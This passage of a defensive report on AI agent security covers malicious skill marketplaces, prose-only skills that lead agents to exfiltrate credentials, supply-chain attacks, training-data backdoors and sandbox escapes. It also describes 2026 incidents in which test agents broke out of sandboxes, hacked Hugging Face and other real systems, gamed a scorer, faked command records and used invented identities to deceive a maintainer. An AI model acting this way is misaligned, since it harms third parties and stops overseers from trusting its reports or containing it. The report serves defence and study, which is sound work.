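The researchers used ToolACE, a dataset of machine-generated conversations, of which 1,043 involve tool calls. Three other language models judged whether each inferred purpose matched the user's original request. The match rate was 85.5 per cent when Gemini-2.5 inferred the purpose, between 83 and 85 per cent with GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, 77.3 per cent with Claude-3.5 and 73.2 per cent with Qwen3.

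These rates are high but not very surprising, since an agent has to copy much of a request into the arguments. The setup also sends all the calls for a request to one server. An agent that uses several operators would reveal less to each, unless they shared their records. In the running example, the ticket vendor could learn which bugs the company is working on and perhaps which customers reported them, but it wouldn't see the repository. Checking the server's description or signature can't reveal an operator who only reads the logs, so the company has to limit what the agent sends.

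### Skills and their marketplaces

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and other files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its main file, SKILL.md, is plain text. A company might download a skill from a marketplace or write its own, such as one that explains how to prepare a software release.

According to Liu, Hu and colleagues, the agent finds a skill that suits the request, the framework adds the skill's text to the context, sometimes in the system prompt, and the model plans its actions accordingly. A stranger's text can therefore become part of the agent's standing instructions. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill needs no conventional exploit, because nothing separates the skill from the agent's authority.

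The marketplaces grew quickly. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) collected 31,132 different skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced skills. *Context Matters* (2026), published in March, gathered 238,180 from three marketplaces and GitHub.

### ClawHavoc and later counts

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people use as a personal assistant, and ClawHub is its skill marketplace. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi Security, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent. According to SC Media, he found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc and disclosed it on 1 February 2026.

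A second researcher, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said the skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and persuaded users to run malicious commands. The commands installed malware that stole wallet keys, SSH credentials and browser passwords. The attack therefore often targeted the user as well as the agent.

The attack also took little effort. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that publishing on ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings. The security company Antiy later attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* notes that some malicious skills survived the marketplace's first removals.

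Later studies produced quite different totals. *Technical Report* (2026) scanned a historical copy of ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, Skills.sh. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected malicious skills to build a test for scanners. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) used program analysis on a full snapshot of ClawHub, then ran the suspicious skills and reviewed the evidence by hand.

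| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, reported by SC Media | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | Everything the audit identified |
| Antiy | ClawHub, up to 5 February 2026 | At least 1,184 | Skills linked to twelve accounts |
| *Technical Report* | Old copy of ClawHub, top 100 on Skills.sh | 76 | Only cases confirmed by hand, with copies counted separately |
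| *MalSkillBench* | Public ClawHub repositories | 703 | Samples for a benchmark |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 on ClawHub, 20 April 2026 | 627 | Confirmed cases among 2,473 candidates |

The share of malicious skills fell from 12 per cent in Koi's audit to just under 1 per cent in the April snapshot, but the number of known malicious skills rose. ClawHub had grown more than twentyfold, the methods differ, and the April study can't count malicious skills that its analysis failed to flag, so the fall doesn't show a twelvefold improvement. Such totals also depend heavily on a few people, since a single account can upload hundreds of near-copies. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 listings, cautions that rates on one of its two marketplaces are closer to rates per publisher than per skill.

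After the marketplace's cleanup, only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable in the registry by 15 July, 19 labelled malicious and four suspicious. But deleting a listing doesn't remove the copies that users have already installed.

Most of these skills were fairly ordinary malware. In 607 of the 703 samples in *MalSkillBench*, a harmless-looking task required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A few skills attacked the agent itself. One pair described the agent as an "Autonomous Digital Sovereign Agent" and included a script that rewrote the agent's prompt so that it would interpret its task as including harvesting prompts and spreading the skill.

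Reading SKILL.md won't reveal everything a skill brings with it, because skills can depend on other skills, software packages and outside services. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced these dependencies in *Skills Are Not Islands* and found that skills usually don't specify exact versions. They also found known malicious skills still present among the dependencies and reported them to the developers. A marketplace listing may also only point to files kept elsewhere. *Context Matters* found that 21,800 listed skills no longer existed in the repositories their listings pointed to. If the files can disappear after someone has reviewed the listing, they can presumably also change.

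### Skills with no malicious code

Many skills contain no scripts. *Context Matters* found scripts in 44.1 per cent of ClawHub's skills and in 11.8 to 15.7 per cent of those in the other three collections. A scanner that looks for dangerous code has nothing to examine in a skill without scripts, but the skill's text can still make the agent write dangerous code.

Liu, Hu and colleagues tested this with skills written entirely in prose. One skill presented credential theft as a compliance rule requiring a routine report of the machine's settings to a monitoring office. The model read the rule while working on an ordinary task, then wrote and ran a program to steal the credentials.

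Researchers combined 12 hostile skills with 50 harmless tasks. Half the skills were designed to steal secrets and half to run code from the attacker's server. The researchers tested three agent frameworks (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex), each with the same three models. They counted a theft as complete only if the exact secrets reached the attacker's server. With GPT-5.4 mini, this happened in 43.7 per cent of cases in Claude Code, 65.0 per cent in OpenClaw and 77.7 per cent in Codex. Success rates for running the attacker's code varied even more. In Claude Code, the rate was 2.7 per cent with GLM-5 and 64.3 per cent with MiniMax-M2.7.

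The researchers then ran the skills through two scanners. SkillScan searches for suspicious keywords and code structures, and LLM Guard runs text through classifiers. The scanners detected up to 99.81 per cent of skills made with earlier attack methods, which include explicit code, but none of the prose skills. After an automated process rewrote the failed skills to make them more effective, the scanners detected at most a third.

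These results begin after someone has installed the skill and the agent has loaded it, so they don't measure how often people would be tricked into installing one. They also cover only two scanners and may not apply to others. Limiting the addresses the agent can contact might have stopped the theft even though the scan missed it.

Liu, Hu and colleagues also claim that better-aligned models are easier to attack this way because they follow apparent rules more faithfully. Three models are too few to establish this, and the results only partly support it. GPT-5.4 mini, their main example, leaked secrets most often on average but was the least likely to run the attacker's code.

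### The Nx attack and the AI tools on its victims' machines

Ordinary software packages present the same risk, and an agent's environment contains plenty of them. Nx is a set of tools for building JavaScript projects, with about 6 million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions that stayed available for four hours. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, gives the maintainers' account of how it happened:

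1. An attacker proposed a change to the Nx repository and put shell commands in its title. An automated workflow that checked titles executed the commands with the repository's permissions.
2. The commands obtained a token with write access. The attacker used it to create a branch with an altered script and start the publishing workflow on that branch.
3. The script sent the attacker the maintainers' token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.
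4. The attacker used that token to upload the malicious versions directly to npm.

When someone installed one of these versions, a script collected credentials and published them in a new public repository on the victim's GitHub account. The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with approval prompts turned off and prompted it to list files likely to contain secrets. Because the malware ran under the developer's account, it could give the agent a task just as the developer would, without prompt injection.

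The security company Wiz examined the leaked data and reported in *s1ngularity's Aftermath* that about half the victims had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused the task in almost a quarter of its interactions, and almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because of default limits on which folders it could search. Other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned nothing sensitive. The attacker changed the prompt twice during the four hours, and a version that described the work as an authorized penetration test drew refusals.

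The AI tools stole data in under a quarter of cases. They contributed more than 20,000 files, but Wiz found fewer than 100 unique working secrets in them. The whole leak exposed over 2,000 secrets, so conventional code collected most of them. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. An agent from 2026 would probably search more competently, although it might also refuse more often.

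### LiteLLM, 24 March 2026

The LiteLLM attack reached at least one victim through an agent's tools. LiteLLM is a router, so machines that run it often hold several valuable keys. At 10:39 UTC, someone uploaded a malicious version, 1.82.7, to PyPI, the Python package registry, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM suspects that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the project ran on its own code. Datadog Security Labs describes the attack as part of a longer campaign that had already reached Trivy, npm and the security company Checkmarx.

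FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware, explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that its engineers hadn't chosen to install the new version. A Model Context Protocol plugin in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, required LiteLLM, so the installer automatically fetched the latest release.

Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python executes every time it starts, whether or not the program uses LiteLLM. The malware gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them and sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's. If the machine had access to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of computers managed together), the malware tried to install a backdoor on every computer in the cluster. It also started new Python processes, each of which ran the malware again, until the machine crashed. Without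 this bug, the malware would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

The sources disagree about how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, repeats a count of 46,996 downloads, but that count assumes the versions were available for 46 minutes, so the total would be higher if PyPI's figure is right. Each download isn't necessarily a separate victim, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

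### Pinning versions

A company can pin its packages, which means telling its installer to accept only an exact version of each one, preferably with a hash of the files. Pinned dependencies protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image. But PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. According to Willison, 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM would have allowed the bad versions.

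The pins have to cover indirect dependencies too, because FutureSearch received LiteLLM through a plugin. Developers do this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything they install. Jia and colleagues recommend similar records for skills and a required list of each skill's dependencies.

Pinning also delays security fixes, and it keeps a malicious version in place if that was the one the company pinned. PyPI discusses a middle option called a dependency cooldown, in which the installer ignores releases until they have been public for some time. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious releases of both Nx and LiteLLM. But a cooldown relies on somebody else finding the malware first, and in LiteLLM's case a crash made the malware much easier to find.

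### What a signature shows

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key published a tool and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the tool is safe. The twelve accounts behind ClawHavoc could have signed every skill they uploaded. The signatures would have linked the skills to those accounts, which nobody yet had reason to distrust.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. The malicious Nx versions had none, which is how the maintainers knew that their own release process hadn't made them. But npm still installed packages without provenance records, as Strumpflohner notes, so the records only protect users whose installer refuses such packages.

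The attacker had started the real Nx publishing workflow on a branch they controlled. If they had published from there instead of stealing the token, the malicious packages might well have had valid provenance, and even a strict installer might have accepted them. Nx now requires a maintainer to approve each release with a second authentication factor, which addresses this weakness more directly.

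### Review and measurement before use

When the company approves a tool that runs on someone else's server, it can have the harness store a hash of the tool's name, description and schema. If any of them changes, the harness doesn't load the tool until a person has reviewed it. This should catch a description that is poisoned after approval, provided the reviewer recognizes it. It won't catch a vendor who changes the server's code but keeps the description the same.

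The harness can detect changes made to a local tool's files since the review by hashing them just before it starts the tool. For a remote tool, the company would need a measurement from attested hardware, like the one Omega supplies for the software it runs. Someone would still have to decide whether the measured code was acceptable.

Running a component in isolation and watching what it does can help with that decision, and *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed its cases this way. A component that waits for a particular trigger may still pass, as two of the malicious routers would have in a short test.

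Evidence for any of these defences is thin. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of those links, and the protection was strong in 32. Only two of the 452 safeguards concerned recovery, even though a company that discovers a malicious package has to assume that its secrets have been stolen. Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them. LiteLLM advised users to replace every credential on an affected machine, which is much quicker if the machine held only a few.

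## How an agent becomes the attacker

After a company replaces its stolen credentials, it still has to decide whether to run the same agent again. That decision depends on how the agent turned hostile. A stranger may have hijacked it through something it read. Someone may have planted a backdoor in its model before deployment, so that a particular trigger sets off harmful behaviour. Or there may have been no attacker, and the agent pursued its assigned task by means its owner never authorised.

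| | Hijacking | Model backdoor | Unauthorised means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can write where the agent reads | Whoever supplied the model or poisoned its training data | No outsider |
| Knowledge needed | That an agent will read the text; knowing its tools helps | What the agent's inputs look like and which actions its harness accepts | None in advance; the agent learns about its surroundings as it works |
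| Duration | Until the text leaves the context, or indefinitely once the agent saves it | As long as anyone uses the model | Usually one task, though the tendency stays in the model |
| Effect of a restart | Ends it, unless the agent reads the text again | None | Ends the attempt, but the same task may provoke another |

### From a ticket to stored memory

Security engineers use the term "kill chain" for the steps an intruder has to complete, any of which a defender might interrupt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) applies the idea to malicious prompts, which it treats as a kind of malware, and divides an attack into seven stages. The stranger's line in ticket 214 could go through all of them:

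1. Initial access. The agent opens the ticket, and the harness puts the line into the context.
2. Privilege escalation. The model does something that its training should have led it to refuse. (In ordinary security this term means gaining a more powerful account. Here the account stays the same, and the stage consists of jailbreaking the model.)
3. Reconnaissance. The agent looks for what it can reach, such as files, tools and the repository token.
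4. Persistence. The agent saves the stranger's instruction to its stored memory.
5. Command and control. The stranger gains a way to send the agent new instructions later.
6. Lateral movement. The instruction spreads to other users or systems, perhaps including the testing firm's agent.
7. Actions on objective. The agent sends out the token.

The paper doesn't claim that every attack fits this list or that the stages are sharply separated. A stranger who wants only the token can skip most of the stages and steal it within one session. Restarting the agent then ends the hijacking, but the attacker already has the token, and the agent will be hijacked again when it next opens the ticket.

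Once the agent has saved the instruction, a restart may make matters worse, because the stranger's text can come back among the agent's standing instructions. Deleting the ticket no longer helps, so the company has to clean the memory and anything else the agent wrote while hijacked and might read again, such as code comments and ticket replies.

The comparison with malware is useful because it draws attention to the later stages of an attack. A company that can't reliably stop a model from obeying a bad instruction can still control what the agent writes to memory and where it sends data. But ordinary malware usually does the same thing each time it runs, whereas a model may ignore an instruction in one session and obey it in the next, so one harmless test is weak evidence that a document is safe.

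### Backdoors planted before deployment

Developers often build an agent by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on records of agents carrying out tasks. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers let a stronger "teacher" model produce the records. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three points at which an attacker could interfere:

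- Training records. The attacker supplies a dataset in which a few records pair an innocent-looking trigger with a harmful action.
- The base model. The attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean records.
- The teacher's environment. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher visits. It contains both the trigger and a prompt injection. The teacher obeys the injection, and the record of its mistake becomes training material for the new agent.

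The last attack makes a brief hijacking permanent. The trained agent may act on the trigger alone, without the explicit instruction the teacher needed. The attacker needs no access to the dataset or the model's weights, only knowledge of what the agent observes and which actions its software accepts.

The researchers ran models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on WebArena and τ-Bench, which tests agents on tool use in settings such as retail. In most tests, the harmful action was sending confidential user information to the attacker's server. The researchers measured how often the agent did this and how often it completed its proper task. In the poisoned-environment tests, the harmful action appeared in 200 of 4,000 training records for τ-Bench (5 per cent) and 1,242 of about 54,000 for WebArena (2.3 per cent).

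A small number of poisoned records made an agent leak user data with over 80 per cent success. The agents still did their normal work well, so an ordinary performance test wouldn't have exposed the backdoor. Further training that rewarded completed tasks improved their performance but didn't remove the backdoor, which makes sense because an agent that leaks data still earns the reward if it finishes its task.

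The defences tested, including those that screened the training data, either missed the attack or raised too many false alarms to be practical. Four guardrail models, which classify content as safe or unsafe, failed to prevent the leaks, as did a method that looks for signs of tampering in the weights.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and the results don't show that an outsider could do the same to a large provider's model. The results matter most to companies that fine-tune openly available models themselves. Blocking unknown network addresses would have stopped the theft in the tests, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that a backdoor could instead make an agent delete data or change permissions.

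### Three reports from the summer of 2026

Agents can also attack systems when no intruder is directing them. In the summer of 2026, three organisations described cases in which agents attacked real systems while trying to complete a test. The accounts are OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). All three organisations were measuring how well models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

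| Organisation | Setting | Boundary crossed | Class of flaw | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal test, after early signs in training | From a sandbox to the internet, then into Hugging Face | Previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and credentials exposed online | Attackers' code on 41 servers; theft of credentials, some private data and four private code repositories |
| Anthropic | Test with an outside partner | From a supposedly offline simulation into three organisations' systems | Accidental internet access, weak passwords and missing login checks | Theft of credentials; access to a database with several hundred rows of production data; malware on 15 systems |
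| AISI | Test with deliberate internet access | From the assigned target to real people and an open-source project | Few limits on internet use and no live monitoring | No resulting real-world harm found |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The behaviour began in training, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server.

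OpenAI had several chances to intervene. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious network traffic to agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After agents overloaded the server on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and replaced it, which erased the messages. The leaders of the response didn't yet know how significant the message board was. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had set up a new board by the next day.

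The July evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

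*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held the flags back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier without breaking into Hugging Face.

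The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task, and some refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. The incident therefore included something close to hijacking, though the instructions came from fellow agents rather than an outside attacker.

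The METR investigation had important limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents made mistakes. The researchers couldn't run the main research model, and their remit didn't cover how its behaviour had arisen in training or how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

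On 19 July, six days after OpenAI's agents lost access to Hugging Face, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on shared machines. Ending the earlier agents' runs had not removed them. The new agents used the keys and code to regain control of the package server, then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Anthropic's three breaches and AISI's 122 runs

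After OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments.

Three models responded to this in different ways. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into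 one company's application, then decided that the company was real and stopped. Anthropic finds it somewhat hopeful that its newest model behaved best, but accepts that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

AISI had intentionally given the agents internet access to download tools, so its case involved no escape. It tested seven models over 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17, and the other two came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol.

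In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. The agent had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them.

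If GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one of the 10 affected runs, about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds. That figure shouldn't serve as a general rate, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

### Faulty tests or capable intruders

Anthropic describes its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. Much of the evidence from the other two cases also points to problems with the tests. Impossible tasks gave OpenAI's agents a reason to look for another way to succeed. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. The agents also lacked protections that customers' agents normally have. After the incident,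 OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face if it had been running.

Fixing the test environments would largely solve the problem if agents became attackers only because they were misinformed about where they were. That explanation fits Anthropic's incidents reasonably well, since the models involved did have false information about their surroundings. Even there, it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real system. Anthropic also concedes that how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package fell short of good behaviour, whatever the model believed.

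It works less well for AISI, where some agents exceeded their task even though they had the instructions needed to solve it properly. It is weakest for OpenAI, which had tried to seal the environment. The agents got out by finding vulnerabilities that the software's developer didn't know about. The same behaviour had appeared in May on a spreadsheet task.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do without human direction. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* (2026), the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher didn't want.

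None of this shows how often deployed agents attack anything. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two reports in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, though they show the risk is real. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* (2026). These incidents make the summer's cases look less isolated, but the count doesn't show how common such behavior is.

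There is a case for treating capable agents as possible intruders even if they rarely misbehave. Ordinary companies also leave network paths open, give agents tasks they can't finish and forget to remove old credentials. A hundredfold reduction in bad behaviour is valuable, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the main message board began with a note from one of them. Once one agent had found the way, others could follow with much less effort. The tests had faults, so the same behaviour shouldn't be expected from every coding agent, but those faults are a poor reason to assume that a deployed agent will stay within its limits.

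### Containment without a verdict on intent

Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). OpenAI identified its models five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and one of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face did not need to know the intent behind the attack to revoke a stolen credential.

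The same applies to the company in the running example. If its repository token works for only one branch, an agent can't use it to push to another, whether the agent is obeying a stranger, responding to a hidden trigger or trying too hard to fix the date bug. The company only has to decide which actions to permit. It may never find out what caused a forbidden action, and asking the agent is unlikely to reveal the cause.

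The cause affects how persistently an agent tries to get around a restriction. A simple injected instruction may name one address and fail if the host blocks it. OpenAI's agents kept looking for other routes, and one later got around a network block. A host should therefore plan for a persistent agent, even if a clumsy hijacking seems more likely. It also can't count on noticing an attack afterwards. Of the three organisations affected in Anthropic's case, the two that the company had reached hadn't detected anything.

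The right repair depends on why the agent misbehaved, and a remedy for one cause may not fix another. After a hijacking, the company has to remove the injected text and every stored copy. It can then use the same model again, but the model will still be vulnerable to future injections. If the model has a backdoor, the company needs a different model, and other models trained on the same records may have it too. If the agent exceeded its task without any attacker, cleaning its memory may help only until someone gives it a similar task.

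Based on its own diagnosis, OpenAI stopped using the research model and others derived from it. It is also training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and is expanding the graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. Anthropic thinks that a prompt clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Clearer prompts are an easy and sensible fix, but they would not help against a backdoor.

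A company can sometimes narrow down the cause by repeating the task with one thing changed at a time. If removing a document stops the harmful action, something in that document probably triggered it. A readable instruction in the document suggests hijacking. If the document contains only an innocent-looking phrase that other models ignore, a backdoor becomes more plausible. If the agent misbehaves even with clean inputs and an empty memory, the cause may be the task or the model's training. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the company has to repeat each test many times, preferably on an isolated machine.

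The records used for such an investigation also need protection from the agent. In 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their set, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence that agents had run one command and made it look as if they had run another. The examples found were small tests, though the researchers couldn't rule out having missed better disguised ones. The false records were aimed at the automated scorer, but they would also mislead a human investigator.

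Even good records may not settle why agents acted as they did. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR's investigators think they were mostly trying to understand the scorer. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. Hiding the solutions would have done little to stop agents that already had their flags, but a way to report an impossible task might have removed their reason to continue. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that access, outsiders can't properly test OpenAI's explanation of how training produced the behaviour, and so can't judge whether its new training addresses the cause.

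## Isolating the agent from its host and its credentials

A company can limit what its agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, which restricts the files, network addresses and system functions a program can use. A sandbox won't stop the line in ticket 214 from hijacking the coding agent, but it limits what the agent can do next. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and find that defences at the point where a model's decisions become actions increasingly aim at containment as well as prevention.

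### Five forms of isolation

A program must send the kernel a request, called a system call, to open a file or use the network. The forms of isolation differ mainly in which kernel handles these requests.

The weakest form of isolation is a system-call filter, a list of the requests that a program may make to the kernel. The agent still runs as an ordinary process on the host's own kernel. The filter adds almost nothing to start-up or running time, but it fails if the list permits too much or if the kernel code that handles a permitted call has a bug. A coding agent needs compilers, test runners and package installers, so its list has to be long. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a list that permitted too much, which let someone who could already run code inside the sandbox run code on the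 host as the current user. That sandbox used a macOS profile, not a Linux system-call filter, but both depend on a correctly written list.

A container gives the agent its own view of files, processes and network connections. The container still shares the host's kernel, as DZone points out, so a kernel bug can give the agent control of the host. So can a flaw in the container engine, the privileged program that creates containers. *One Megabyte to Root* (Tokarev, 2026) reports such a flaw in Docker Engine, the most widely used container engine. Some companies add a plugin that inspects each request to the engine and refuses dangerous ones. The engine dropped any request body over one megabyte before passing the request to the plugin, then carried out the request anyway. The Hacker News (2026) reports that version 29.3.1 fixes the flaw. An attacker needs access to the engine to exploit it,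 and developers sometimes give an agent that access so it can build its own containers.

A third approach puts a substitute kernel between the agent and the real one. Google's gVisor, the best-known example, is an ordinary program that receives the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself. The agent can reach the host's kernel only through the smaller set of calls that gVisor makes, so an attacker usually needs one bug in gVisor and another in the host. Each system call takes longer, which can noticeably slow a job that opens thousands of small files, such as a test suite, but hardly affects a long calculation.

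A microVM is a virtual machine without most of the usual virtual hardware, so it typically starts in well under a second. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, calls it the standard way to run untrusted code for agents. Each microVM has its own kernel, so a bug in that kernel should give an attacker control of only the microVM. To reach the host, the attacker also needs either a flaw in the hypervisor or something that the host deliberately shares with the microVM, such as a folder.

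The strongest form of isolation is a separate physical machine, which shares no memory or processor with anything the company wants to protect. The machine still has a network connection and usually some credentials. OpenAI's agents got out through a server that supplied software packages, and separate hardware would not have blocked that route.

| Form | What the agent still shares with the host | What defeats it | Cost |
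|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter | The kernel, and any files that other rules don't hide | A list that permits too much, or a kernel bug | Almost none |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel bug, or a flaw in the container engine | Very little |
| Kernel in user space | The kernel, through fewer calls | Usually two bugs in a row | Slower file and network operations |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor, the processor and any shared folders | A hypervisor flaw, or misuse of something shared | Under a second to start, plus memory and disk for a second system |
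| Separate machine | The network | Exposed services and stolen credentials | A whole machine, and minutes to start one |

The tests of Omega imply that agents' turns took about 27 per cent longer in full-sized virtual machines than in containers. A microVM may be faster. Disk space can matter too. Docker (2026) reports in its release notes that an August update saved about 3.9 gigabytes on the host for sandboxes running Claude.

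Companies can also combine these forms of isolation. According to Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox*, Vercel runs customers' code in a container inside a microVM, so an attacker has to escape both.

### An escape from a virtual machine

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, could escape from a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. They used CVE-2026-46331, a publicly recorded flaw in the Linux kernel that lets a program gain privileges it shouldn't have. Once on the host, the agent could reach SSH keys and cloud credentials, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, but people who run the agent locally remain exposed, according to the article. The researchers supplied the exploit, although the headline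 suggests that the agent escaped on its own initiative.

SC Media UK's brief, which relies on another outlet's story, doesn't explain how a flaw in Linux gave access to a Mac. Control of the guest's kernel shouldn't be enough to reach the host. Accomplish AI advises users to restrict the agent's access to folders, which suggests that the attack may have reached the Mac through a shared folder.

Sandboxes for coding agents have a known weakness in the folders they share with the host, which let the agent's work appear on the developer's machine. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in microVMs, shares the project folder by default. A hijacked agent can leave a Git hook there, a script that Git runs automatically during certain operations. When the developer later performs one of those operations outside the sandbox, the hook runs with her permissions, and `git diff` doesn't show the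 hook. Docker offers an option that gives the agent its own copy of the project. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese article based on a post by Docker, reports that the security company Pillar Security escaped the sandboxes of four coding agents in a similar way, by writing files inside the sandbox that tools outside later trusted.

An attack can also spread from one sandbox to another. Docker's sandboxes keep agent skills in a shared store that each new sandbox can read and write unless the user opts out. If a hijacked agent changes a skill, the next agent that loads it can receive the attacker's instructions, even though neither agent has touched the host.

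### Network limits

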